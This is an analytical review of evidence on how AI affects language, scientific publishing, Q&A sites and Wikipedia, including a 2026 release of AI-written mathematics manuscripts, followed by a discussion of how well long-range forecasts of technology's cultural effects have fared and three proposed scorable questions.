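A before-and-after comparison of CHI papers can easily overstate chatbots' effect on language. Average word length, vocabulary and reading difficulty all changed more between 2021–2023 and 2024–2026 than between any earlier pair of three-year periods in the conference's history. But word choice began to change around 2021, and authors submitted that year's papers in September 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT existed.

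At about the same time, the conference nearly tripled in size, published many more papers about AI and, in 2021, abolished page limits. Kosch and colleagues could rule out the growth in AI papers as the full explanation, because words such as "of" and "across", which carry no topic, were enough to distinguish papers from before and after 2024 with good accuracy. They had no such check for new authors or new submission rules. They conclude that chatbots accelerated an existing trend, which is reasonable, but their data can't show by how much.

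Before-and-after data work best when a change is sudden and specific to AI. The rise of "delve" was convincing evidence because it came soon after ChatGPT's release, was largest among people likely to use chatbots, and involved a word that ChatGPT demonstrably overused. A slow change in what people consider polite, or in how willing they are to argue, would have none of these features. Researchers would also have no equivalent of the podcast study's comparison words, because nobody can list the opinions that chatbots don't influence.

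Countries that ban chatbots don't provide a clean comparison group. Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy, whom Holzwarth and colleagues cite, found that scientists used ChatGPT more in countries that prohibit it. People who choose not to use AI aren't a clean comparison either, since they differ from users in other ways and still read and hear what users write and say.

The problem gets worse with time. If the expected trend for "these" is wrong by half a percentage point a year, the error accounts for only 1.5 points of a 17-point gap after three years, but could account for the whole gap after 34. A study of the first few years can therefore identify AI's influence quite well without an unexposed group, but the same method would fail over the generations it would take for a change of trajectory to become visible.

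## Changes in science and shared reference works

Scientists used AI to analyse data for decades before they used it to write, so their papers can show its influence from long before ChatGPT. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied whether AI changes what scientists work on as well as how much they publish. They examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology.

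To find the papers that used AI, the researchers trained a language model, BERT, to recognise them from titles and abstracts. Tested against a sample that human experts had labelled by hand, the model had an F1 score of 0.875 out of 1. A high F1 score means that the model found most of the AI papers and wrongly flagged few others. It flagged 310,957 papers, or 0.75 per cent of the total.

An AI paper in this sense might use a neural network to spot tumours in scans. A biology paper whose prose was polished by a chatbot doesn't count unless its title or abstract mentions this. Chatbots were available for little more than two of the 45 years, and Hao and colleagues call their analysis of that short period preliminary. The study therefore mainly covers older kinds of machine learning.

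### Gains for individual scientists

Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received almost five times as many citations. Among junior scientists who went on to lead a research project, those who used AI took 7.3 years on average, compared with 8.7 for those who didn't.

Scientists who take up AI may have more money, mathematical training or ambition than others, which would have helped them anyway. The career analysis also classes a scientist as an AI user if she has published at least one AI paper, so productive scientists are more likely to be included by chance. If every paper had a 0.75 per cent chance of involving AI, a scientist with 50 papers would have a 31 per cent chance of counting as a user, compared with less than 4 per cent for a scientist with five.

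Hao and colleagues found that the advantage remained when they compared scientists with similar early careers. This makes it less likely that existing differences between scientists who adopt AI and those who don't explain the whole gap, but they acknowledge that they can't fully establish causation.

### How to measure the breadth of a field

To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues used a second model, SPECTER 2.0, which turns a paper's title and abstract into 768 numbers. These numbers act as coordinates, and papers on similar subjects lie close together. The researchers drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers at random from each field, and found the average position c of each group. They then measured how far the most distant paper lay from it:

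Knowledge extent = max ‖p(i) − c‖,

where p(i) is the position of paper i. They repeated this 1,000 times per field. The median extent was 4.63 per cent smaller for AI papers, and the difference appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70 per cent of over 200 subfields.

Extent is the distance from the average to the farthest paper, so it depends on a single paper. If 999 papers lie within 10 units of the average and one lies 14 units away, the extent is 14, but it is at most 10 if that paper is left out of the sample. Drawing many samples reduces the effect of chance. AI papers were also more concentrated when measured by entropy, which depends on how evenly papers are spread across topics.

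A larger problem is that the study compares AI papers with other papers, but its summary claims that AI "shrinks" the range of topics scientists study. A library doesn't become narrower when it buys a shelf of books on one subject, because it still has the old books. Science as a whole would narrow only if AI drew people away from topics they would otherwise have studied.

AI may well be drawing scientists toward data-rich topics. Using it brings them large personal rewards, and Hao and colleagues found that they used it mostly where data were plentiful, while a topic's funding and earlier impact made almost no difference. Questions about the origins of natural phenomena often have little data, so they could lose researchers. But papers that share any method may resemble one another because their abstracts describe the same steps. Comparing AI papers with papers that used another popular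 tool, such as electron microscopes, would show how much of the 4.63 per cent narrowing is specific to AI.

Hao and colleagues also measured how often papers that cite the same work cite one another. If n papers cite a work and there are k citations among them, engagement is

2k / (n(n−1)).

Ten papers could contain 45 such citations, so nine citations would give an engagement of 20 per cent. Engagement was 22 per cent lower around AI papers, which in this example would mean seven citations instead of nine. Hao and colleagues call this "lonely crowds", in which people gather around a popular topic without building on each other's work.

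A more cheerful explanation is that many fields use the same AI tools. A plant breeder and a cancer researcher may both cite the same program for predicting protein structures but have no reason to cite each other. Consistent with this, the papers that cited an AI paper covered 3.46 per cent more ground than those that cited other work.

In *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026) looked at the novelty of individual papers rather than the breadth of a group. In a sample of over a million publications, AI papers were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely to rank in the top tenth for creativity, which the study defines as novelty combined with citations. Papers that applied existing AI tools stood out for combining earlier knowledge in unusual ways, and papers that adapted AI to a particular problem were more likely to introduce new terms.

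This is consistent with the narrowing that Hao and colleagues found, because papers can be novel and still resemble one another, just as Go players can all copy the same new opening. But it weakens the claim that AI research is merely repetitive.

### More papers and weaker signs of quality

The best evidence on the effects of language models in particular comes from Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*. They studied 2.1 million preprints (papers posted before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024. They used word patterns in abstracts to identify each author's first AI-assisted paper, then compared that author's later output with that of similar authors who showed no sign of AI use.

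Output rose by 36 per cent in a repository that covers mainly physics, mathematics and computing, by 53 per cent in biology and by 60 per cent in the social sciences. In biology, output rose by 89 per cent among authors with Asian names at Asian institutions. This fits the idea that language models help most where people find writing in English hardest.

These figures probably overstate the effect. An author counts as adopting AI on the date of a paper she has just finished, so recorded adoption tends to fall during productive spells. Kusumegi and colleagues mention this problem and say that their study doesn't identify causes.

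The finding about quality is more worrying. Among papers without signs of AI, those with more complex writing were more likely to reach a peer-reviewed journal or conference. Among AI-assisted papers, more complex writing went with a lower chance of publication. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine learning conference showed the same reversal.

Polished prose used to take effort, so it was a rough sign that the authors had taken care over the rest of the paper. Editors who can no longer rely on that sign may turn to an author's reputation or university instead, which would hurt the newcomers whom language models had helped.

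The same study found that AI led readers to a wider range of literature. After Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine Bing in February 2023, compared with people who arrived from Google, those who arrived from Bing opened books 26 per cent more often and chose papers that were slightly newer and less cited. After authors began to use language models, their reference lists changed in the same directions. AI might therefore narrow what scientists write about while widening what they read. Alternatively, the two results might differ because one concerns machine learning as a research method and the other concerns chatbots.

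### The earlier dispute over online journals

Researchers had a similar argument about online journals. In *Electronic Publication and the Narrowing of Science and Scholarship*, James Evans (2008) studied 34 million articles and found that as more journal issues came online, scientists cited newer articles and fewer of them. He suggested that online searches and links took people quickly to the prevailing opinion, which could speed up consensus and narrow the range of ideas they built on. Evans is also one of the four researchers behind the 2026 study of AI.

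The reply came within months. Larivière, Gingras and Archambault (2008), in *The decline in the concentration of citations, 1900–2007*, counted citations to over 27 million papers and found that they had become *less* concentrated:

| Share of papers that received 80 per cent of citations | 1990 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 24% | 33% |
| Natural sciences and engineering | 23% | 28% |
| Social sciences | 19% | 28% |

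Larivière and colleagues called their evidence "practically irrefutable", but it describes the overall trend in citation, and they admit that they didn't test online availability. Evans estimated the effect of putting journals online. Both papers could be right if online search narrowed citation a little and something else widened it more.

One of their measures, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, also falls almost automatically as science grows. It adds up the squares of each paper's share of citations. When citations are spread equally, the index is 0.01 for 100 papers and 0.001 for 1,000.

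*Global citation inequality is on the rise* (Nielsen and Andersen, 2021) added to the dispute by counting citations by scientist instead of by paper. The most cited 1 per cent of scientists received 14 per cent of citations in 2000 and 21 per cent in 2015. Citations can spread across more papers while a few scientists collect more of them. For example, a scientist might have one paper with 100 citations and, ten years later, five papers with 40 each. Her total would have doubled even though none of the five was cited as often as the first paper had been.

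Something similar could easily happen with AI. Researchers who count topics, references, papers and people may go on getting different answers for years. The most useful addition to Hao and colleagues' work would be a test like Larivière and colleagues' that tracked the breadth of whole fields over time, including both AI papers and other papers.

### Questions that people no longer ask in public

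The programmers' forum Stack Overflow received more than 200,000 new questions a month at its peak in 2014 and fewer than 5,000 in December 2025. The decline began well before ChatGPT, so the raw figures don't show how much of it chatbots caused.

Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, compared Stack Overflow with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less useful at the time. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by 25 per cent relative to these sites. Some users of the comparison sites probably had access to ChatGPT too, so the real effect may have been larger.

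In *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024) found no decline in programmers' groups on Reddit, and they think social ties kept people there. A chatbot can provide working code, but it isn't much of a substitute for a group of regulars who know one another.

Fewer questions need not mean less new knowledge. If a beginner asks a chatbot how to reverse a list, a question already answered many times in public, the public record loses nothing. Votes offer a rough test of whether only such routine questions disappeared, because losing them should raise the average vote. Suppose 80 of every 100 questions are routine and get one vote each, while the other 20 are new and get five each. The average is 1.8 votes, and it rises to about 2.1 if 25 routine questions disappear. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found no significant change in ratings,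 and similar declines among experienced and inexperienced users, so the loss probably went beyond routine questions. Burtch and colleagues, however, found the decline concentrated among newer users. Votes are also a poor measure of novelty, because an answer to a common problem helps more people than an answer to a new one.

A programmer who doesn't post a question on the site may still have solved the problem in a private conversation with a chatbot, or published the solution elsewhere, such as in a program's documentation. Less knowledge is produced only if nobody solves the problem at all. That case matters most in the knowledge-collapse model, but question counts can't show how often it happens.

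Wikipedia has lost readers, but far fewer. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs it, reported in October 2025 that page views by people had fallen by about 8 per cent from the same months of 2024. It attributed the fall partly to AI answers in search results. *Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement* (Reeves, Yin and Simperl, 2024) found no fall in views, visitors, edits or editors across 12 language editions, but readership had grown less in languages where ChatGPT was available than in those where it wasn't.

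Wikipedia could gradually lose editors if people get its facts from chatbots instead of the site. Editors usually start as readers, and people who rely on a chatbot never see the edit button. The number of new editors is therefore a better warning sign than page views, since a drop in readership doesn't itself make articles worse. Because Wikipedia forbids original research, its decline would affect how people store and check knowledge more than how they discover it.

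### 722 mathematics manuscripts

If AI systems do research themselves, public knowledge could grow even as people contribute less. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts that an unreleased model had largely produced. It had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The manuscripts form 372 families of related results. If each family answers one problem, the model produced results that OpenAI judged significant for about 9 per cent of the problems.

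Some of the claims are major. The Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859, is that certain zeros of a function all have real part 1/2. One manuscript claims that none has a real part greater than 7/8, which is weaker but would still be remarkable. Another claims to prove the Unique Games Conjecture, a well-known open problem in theoretical computer science.

OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The withdrawals followed the discovery of a wrong sign, which broke an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others used. OpenAI also revised 14 more manuscripts. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credited its own internal audit with the discovery, while other reports credit outside experts.

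Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that by late November about 42 per cent of the main results had a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. If each family has one main result, about 216 still had no Lean proof. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the work to be correct or fixable, but also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. If 5 per cent of the 216 were wrong, about 11 results would be false, and as the wrong sign showed, one error can spread to whatever depends on it.

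A Lean proof settles whether the reasoning is valid. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) points out that it doesn't settle whether a result is new or important. People still have to judge that, and few are able to. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in his area and found seven relevant, only one of which had a Lean proof. He expects the community to need time to accept the results.

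Mathematicians disagree about what the release means for their field. Michael Douglas of Harvard called it the start of a new era. The Association for Human Mathematics called it a demonstration of power instead of scholarship, and asked mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. Sutherland wants the company to list the problems its model failed to solve, which would show how typical its successes are. Several mathematicians suspect that the model chose some of the questions itself, because they were so specialised or went against expert opinion. OpenAI didn't respond when *Scientific American* asked about this. If the mathematicians are right, AI has begun to affect which questions people ask as well as how they answer them.

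### Research without a proof checker

Mathematics is an unusually favourable case because a machine can check the answer. Kirgis and colleagues tested more open-ended work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), giving agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers on AI. The agents handled all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results. A repeat of one case with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

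Two cases can't establish a failure rate, since even agents that succeeded three times out of four would fail twice in a row about 6 per cent of the time. The original researchers may also judge a rival answer to their own question harshly. Still, the contrast with mathematics fits Acemoglu and colleagues' expectation that AI discovery will work best where checking is easy. AI could then make knowledge grow much faster in fields where a proof checker or a quick experiment can test results than in, say, history or education.

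### Can knowledge grow while fewer people understand it?

Some of the new mathematics is hard to read even for specialists. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Other manuscripts are better, and one mathematician thought that the ones he saw cited earlier work unusually well.

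Suppose a field has 10,000 results, and 9,000 of them are each understood by at least one living person. Every year, 3 per cent of the understood results are lost to living memory as experts retire or forget them, and people learn some others. AI then starts adding 1,000 correct results a year. The table compares the outcome if people keep learning 300 results a year with the outcome if they learn only 200 because they do less research themselves.

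| | Now | After 10 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results in the literature | 10,000 | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| Results understood, if people learn 300 a year | 9,000 | 9,260 | 9,600 |
| Results understood, if people learn 200 a year | 9,000 | 8,390 | 7,600 |

Human understanding could rise or fall as the scientific literature grows. In two examples with invented numbers, the literature quadruples. In the first, people understand more than ever, though a smaller share of the whole, while in the second they understand less each decade. Counts of papers, citations or even verified proofs would look the same in both.

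It isn't obvious that using AI's results without understanding them would be bad, since engineers can use theorems they can't prove and nobody understands more than a small part of modern science. But a proof also contains methods that people can use elsewhere. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* notes that work on a hard problem can produce new techniques and reveal connections between fields. People who have only the conclusion must rely on AI to choose and take the next step.

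Fewer people may also get the training, since doctoral students who aren't on a team don't learn what its members learn. In Hao and colleagues' data, teams behind AI papers averaged two junior scientists, compared with 2.9 for other teams. That is only a correlation, and some of the juniors missing from AI teams may have been working elsewhere.

Researchers could measure understanding by picking results at random each year, asking specialists to explain them without AI, and recording how many can. The number matters because a result that only one person understands is lost to the field when that person retires. If each expert has a 50 per cent chance of leaving the field within a generation, independently of the others, the chance of losing all of them is 50 per cent with one expert but about 3 per cent with five.

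Researchers could also plant errors in proofs, with the editors' consent, and time how long readers without AI take to find them. Another test is whether later papers by people use the method of an AI proof or only cite its conclusion. All of these tests need a baseline. Researchers can still ask specialists today how much of their field they understand, but if they don't, nobody in 2050 will be able to reconstruct what specialists would have said in 2026.

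## How well cultural change can be forecast

Anyone checking in 2050 whether people foresaw AI's effects on culture will need forecasts written before those effects appeared. Some of today's predictions will be too vague to use. The record of earlier forecasts shows how to write better ones and how far to trust them.

### What makes a forecast scorable

A scorable forecast gives an event, a date, a probability and a source of evidence that will settle whether the event happened. Luke Muehlhauser's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), a review written for a grantmaking organisation, found that many long-range forecasts lacked at least one of these.

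His examples show the difference precision makes. A 1980 forecast put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, about 3 per cent above the actual figure of a little over 6.1 billion. A 1964 forecast was that "reliable weather forecasts" would come into use between 1972 and 1988. Nobody can say whether that came true without deciding how accurate a weather forecast has to be to count as reliable.

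Even a precisely worded forecast can't be checked without access to the evidence. In a talk described by Long Now (2015), the psychologist Philip Tetlock gave a 70 per cent chance that in ten years' time national intelligence estimates would contain ten times as many numerical probabilities as in 2005. The forecast is clear, but governments keep most such documents secret.

The usual way to score a probability is the Brier score:

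(f − x)²,

where f is the forecast probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gives an event an 80 per cent chance scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and answering 50 per cent to everything always scores 0.25.

Forecasters can expect the best score by giving the probability they actually believe. If an event has an 80 per cent chance, a forecaster who gives that figure can expect a score of 0.16. Claiming to be certain that it will happen would raise the expected score to 0.20, which is worse.

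A low score may reflect easy questions rather than skill. For example, anyone can score close to zero by predicting every year that Iceland won't build a nuclear bomb. Researchers therefore compare forecasters' scores with that of a simple baseline, such as assuming that nothing will change or that the past trend will continue.

### Old predictions about the telephone

The closest evidence on forecasting a technology's social effects is *Forecasting the Telephone* (1983), by the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool. According to a post on ibiblio, the book covers predictions by experts and others about how the telephone would change people's lives. Pool compared these predictions with what happened and asked which forecasting methods had worked.

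Some early predictions were very good. In 1878 Alexander Graham Bell described to investors a system of wires that would connect homes, shops and factories through a central office. He expected it to link cities eventually. At the time, most customers rented telephones in pairs to connect two fixed points. A year later William Preece, an engineer at the British Post Office, thought Britain needed telephones less than America did because it had plenty of messenger boys.

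Pool thought the best forecasters had considered what customers would pay for as well as what engineers could build. But Bell was raising money for the system he described, so his forecast was partly a business plan, and it succeeded because of his influence on events as well as his foresight.

Bell and Preece predicted how people would use the telephone, which is easier than predicting how that use would affect society. Telephones let managers work in city-centre towers far from their factories, but they also made it easier to live and work in the suburbs. A prediction in 1900 that the telephone would "transform the city" would have looked right whichever effect was larger.

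In hindsight, readers tend to interpret a vague prediction as a correct one. Researchers could check for this by asking some judges to rate each prediction and others to rate its opposite. If both groups judged their version correct, the prediction was too vague to count. The surviving predictions are also a biased sample, because people are more likely to preserve and quote those by someone who became famous. The telephone's early commentators rarely gave probabilities, so researchers cannot calculate their Brier scores.

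Elon University and Pew later built a database of predictions made about the internet between 1990 and 1995 (Pew Research Center, 2005). They started much earlier in the technology's life than Pool did, so they had less chance to select predictions by their outcomes. However, most of these predictions lack probabilities.

### Machines are easier to foresee than their consequences

The historian Jill Lepore reviewed a set of forecasts made in 1968 about the world of 2018. She concluded, as quoted in The Frailest Thing's *What Can We Learn From Past Visions of the Technological Future?* (2018), that people had invented most of the machines the forecasters expected, but that most of those machines had wildly different consequences from the ones predicted. J. R. Pierce of Bell Labs correctly predicted that people would send pictures and text and operate distant computers almost as widely as they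 used the telephone, but he wrote of the effects, "What all this will do to the world I cannot guess." Lepore counted Pool among the more prescient contributors, so social forecasting does not always fail.

In *Asking the wrong questions*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans (2017) writes that his grandfather foresaw much of the modern world, but in the 1950s could not imagine why his own daughter wanted to work. Evans finds the same blind spot in old science fiction, where spaceships have paper tickets and all the pilots are men.

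By contrast, a 1982 report discussed by Pew Research Center was wrong about the technology but described fairly well what people would do with the internet. It predicted that teletext and videotex, which delivered text to televisions and special terminals, would be widespread by 1998, and that people would use them to send messages, find information and shop. The forecast may have been easier than Pierce's, because people already wanted to do all of these things.

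Technology forecasts have a mixed record even when they predict only whether an invention will arrive. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they considered very likely by 2000. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002), a panel judged fewer than half of these forecasts to be good and timely. About 80 per cent of those in computers and communication were correct, compared with less than about half in every other field.

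If "very likely" meant 90 per cent and half the innovations arrived, the average Brier score would be 0.41, much worse than the 0.25 from answering 50 per cent every time. If 80 per cent arrived, the score would be 0.17. Albright attributes the success of the computing forecasts to steady trends towards better and cheaper equipment, which were already visible in 1967. Forecasters could extend those trends, but they had no comparable trend for predicting what people would think of one another once everyone had a computer.

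*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) compared nine features of technology forecasts and found that only the method and the time horizon made a statistically significant difference to accuracy. Quantitative forecasts were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. Most predictions about AI and culture are qualitative and long-range, so they have both disadvantages.

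It is hard to say how large those disadvantages are. Muehlhauser commissioned a follow-up to this research that focused on long-range forecasts, but found it hard to learn much from the results. Few of the forecasters had stated their confidence, and there was usually no baseline for judging whether a correct forecast had been difficult. He also found the random baselines in Fye and colleagues' study unconvincing. When he published his review, he knew of no study that had scored a large and varied set of forecasts made ten or more years ahead without such problems.

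### Scored forecasts over 25 years

Tetlock began collecting some of the missing data in 1988. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored predictions about which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers and which borders would change. Thirteen people made forecasts in 1988 and 34 in 1997, looking 5, 10 and 25 years ahead.

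The table gives average Brier scores. The baseline assigns every case the same probability, equal to the share of cases that changed. This gives it an unfair advantage, because nobody could have known that share at the time of the forecasts.

| Topic and period | Share that changed | Baseline | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
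| Nuclear status, 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear status, 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Specialists in nuclear weapons forecast well even over 25 years, with an error score half the baseline's. On average, they gave a 72 per cent chance to the cases in which a country became a declared nuclear power and 9 per cent to the cases in which it did not. Specialists in border disputes did no better than non-specialists. On borders, forecasters beat the baseline by about a third over five years but only about an eighth over 25.

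Tetlock and colleagues' results on nuclear proliferation are evidence that some long-range forecasting is possible, but they rest on very few events. Only three countries changed their nuclear status: India, Pakistan and North Korea. The study also chose questions that would give forecasters a "sporting chance", about things that change slowly and for reasons that experts partly understand. A country that wants a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which takes years to produce, but nobody knows of a similar requirement for a change in a culture's values.

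The same study shows how a rare event can reverse a ranking of forecasters. In 1997 the nuclear specialists thought a nuclear war less likely than the other forecasters did. Since none happened, the specialists had the better average score over 10 and 25 years, 0.01 compared with 0.06. If a nuclear war had broken out in the first ten years, they would have had the worse score, 0.85 compared with 0.73. Similarly, a forecast that AI will have no lasting effect on culture could score well for decades and then turn out to be badly wrong.

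Some of these forecasters also estimated the risk of nuclear war over 50 and 100 years. The last of those forecast periods ends in 2097.

### Social scientists against simple baselines

*Insights into the accuracy of social scientists’ forecasts of societal change* (Grossmann, Rotella and colleagues, 2023) covers subjects much closer to culture than nuclear weapons and borders, including life satisfaction, political polarisation, and attitudes to race and to women's careers. In the first of two forecasting tournaments, which began in May 2020, 86 teams of social scientists received just over three years of monthly American data on 12 such measures, then predicted each of the next 12 months. The second tournament had 120 teams, who could use six more months of data.

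To compare measures with different scales, the researchers divided each team's average error by the typical month-to-month change in the earlier data. Lower scores are better, as with the Brier score. For example, if a measure of polarisation usually moved by 2 points a month and a team's forecasts were off by 3 points on average, the team would score 1.5.

On average, the social scientists' forecasts were no more accurate than those of simple statistical models. One predicted the historical average, another projected the latest value forward with random changes, and a third extended the past trend in a straight line. The scientists' forecasts were also no more accurate than the averaged guesses of 802 members of the public.

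Teams forecast more accurately when they had expertise in the subject, combined several disciplines, used simple models and based their predictions on earlier data. A parallel study of psychological scientists had similarly disappointing results, according to PsyPost's *Mega project raises questions about psychological scientists accuracy in predicting societal change*.

The pandemic made 2020 unusually hard to predict, so the result is limited evidence about quieter periods. It is still relevant to AI if AI changes culture quickly, since that would not be a quiet period either. Cultural change may also be hard to forecast because people copy each other. In the Music Lab experiment, this copying let small early differences determine which songs became popular, and forecasters can't see such accidents in past trends.

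Grossmann and colleagues tested forecasts over a single year, and the results were poor. Longer forecasts wouldn't necessarily be worse, because a slow trend can be easier to see over ten years than over one. But the results give no reason to trust a social scientist's unaided judgement about the next generation's values.

### Forecasting from the history of printing

When there is no trend to extend, people often turn to history. In *The Information Age and the Printing Press*, written for the research organisation RAND, Dewar (1998) tried to forecast the internet's effects by comparing it with printing. He argued that printing was the first technology to let one person reach many with a lasting record, and that networked computers were the first to let many people reach many others. Both changed how people preserve, find, own and acquire knowledge. Since printing had transformed Europe,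 he expected networked computers to have similarly profound effects.

Dewar drew four main conclusions:

- The changes would be as dramatic as those that followed printing.
- Unintended consequences would dominate.
- The full effects would take decades to appear.
- Governments should leave the internet unregulated and experiment with policy.

The first three are hard to prove wrong. Dewar could already point to an unintended consequence, because engineers had built an early computer network to share computing power and its users soon turned it into a mail service. But almost every widely used technology has some effects that nobody planned, and he gave no way to measure whether the unplanned effects dominated. If the internet had seemed to change little by 2010, he could have replied that the full effects would take longer.

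His specific predictions are easier to check. His deliberately conservative forecast for 2010 was that about 50 per cent of American households would have a computer and 30 per cent would be online. Households had passed both levels by 2000, according to the US Census Bureau. By 2010 about 77 per cent had a computer and 71 per cent had internet access. His forecast was right as a minimum but would have been much too low as a best guess.

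Scientists made a similar mistake about their own journals. A 1991 report for the American Physical Society predicted the technology well but did not expect journals to be widely available electronically until around 2020. The society later planned to have all its journals online by 1998.

One of Dewar's best predictions was a reference work he called an "Internet book", which readers would constantly update and which would link each part to further information. He argued that a large group of people would have to write it. Wikipedia, founded in 2001, fits this description closely. Yet like Pierce 30 years earlier, Dewar was reluctant to predict how such a book would affect society.

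Dewar was much less successful on copyright, which he said would not work on networked computers. Copying did become easy, and the music industry lost a lot of money. But streaming services now pay to license songs and films, and in 2025 the AI company Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case over pirated books. Dewar also repeated the writer John Perry Barlow's prediction that encryption would become the main technical means of protection. That was closer to the truth, since streaming services encrypt what they send, but they also rely on copyright law.

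Dewar based his advice on regulation on a few historical comparisons, arguing that the countries that controlled printing least had gained the most from it. China has since censored the internet heavily and still produced some of the world's largest internet companies. One exception doesn't refute him, but his evidence also came from a small number of countries that differed in many other ways.

Dewar set out to find parallels, and he treated a larger number of them as making the forecast more likely. This is a weakness because someone looking for similarities between two large historical changes will usually find plenty. A fairer test would also count the differences, and would choose the comparison before looking at what it implied. Dewar recognised part of the problem, calling his paper "speculation of the highest order" and warning against concluding that the internet would develop just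 as printing had.

Forecasts also depend heavily on which earlier technology AI is compared with. Someone who compares AI with printing will expect a century or more of upheaval, while someone who compares it with television might expect modest effects that begin soon after it arrives. In *The Printing Press as Metaphor*, Elyse Graham (2016) observes that people constantly look for an image of themselves in the past. A comparison can still suggest what to look for, such as an institution that adopts a technology and then loses control of it, as the Catholic Church did with printing, but it can't show how likely this is to happen again.

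### What people now expect from AI

Most published expectations about AI and culture are opinions. In Elon University's 2025 canvass, *Being Human in 2035*, about 300 experts considered how AI would change 12 human traits and abilities over the next ten years. They expected AI to do mostly harm to nine of them, including empathy and the capacity for deep thinking. The three exceptions were curiosity and learning, decision-making, and creativity.

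The American public was more pessimistic about creativity than the experts were. In Pew's 2025 survey *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, 53 per cent of adults thought AI would make people worse at thinking creatively, and 16 per cent thought it would make them better. No one will be able to tell in 2035 which group was right, because neither survey specified how to measure creativity.

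The 53 per cent is also easy to misread as a probability. If everyone in a country thought there was a 60 per cent chance that AI would harm creativity, they might all answer that they expected harm. The survey would then show 100 per cent agreement on something people considered only slightly more likely than not.

Surveys like these can't provide a track record, but they have other uses. The National Academies point out that a forecast can succeed without being accurate. If the experts' worry about deep thinking led schools to teach it better, the prediction would turn out wrong because people had acted on it.

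The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock works, and the forecasting website Metaculus collect probability forecasts about AI with specific dates. Their best-known AI questions are about when systems will reach a particular level of ability. Answers to those questions can be scored, but they provide little information about culture, just as Pierce's correct prediction about computers gave him no information about their effects.

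*The promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting* says that even the long-range forecasts in a forecasting tournament read more like opinion polls. A distant event depends on more steps than forecasters can keep track of, which is a good reason to expect low accuracy. But if a forecast includes a date and a probability, others can at least learn from it when it turns out to be a bad one.

Nobody appears to have scored probability forecasts, made ten or more years ahead, of how a single technology would change culture. Pool studied this kind of effect but had no probabilities to score. Tetlock and colleagues scored long-range probability forecasts, but these were about nuclear proliferation and changes to national borders. Grossmann and colleagues studied forecasts of social attitudes, but only a year ahead and without isolating the effect of any one technology.

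### Three questions that someone could score

Researchers could start to fill this gap with questions that reuse existing measurements. These three would all come due in about ten years:

1. **Speech.** Take the 36 words that Yakura and colleagues found most characteristic of ChatGPT, and keep those that the most popular chatbots of 2036 no longer overuse. In unscripted English-language science and technology podcasts from that year, will at least a third of them be more than 10 per cent above the level that their comparison words predict?
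2. **Science.** In at least four of the six disciplines that Hao and colleagues studied, will papers from 2035 cover a narrower range of topics than papers from 2025, using the same model and sampling method but including all papers, whether or not they used AI?
3. **Reference works.** Will fewer than half as many people make their first edit to the English Wikipedia in 2035 as in 2025, according to the Wikimedia Foundation's figures?

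The speech question tests whether a change lasts after its cause has gone. It leaves out words that chatbots still overuse, because people could still be picking those up from chatbots. The question should be void if fewer than ten words remain, because one or two words could then decide the answer.

The other two questions test the direction of change but not its cause. Fewer people might edit Wikipedia because of a new law or a rival site rather than AI. A forecaster could give separate probabilities for different levels of AI use, but this would only show whether AI use and editing were related. To test the cause, researchers would need a comparison group, such as language communities that got good chatbots several years later than others.

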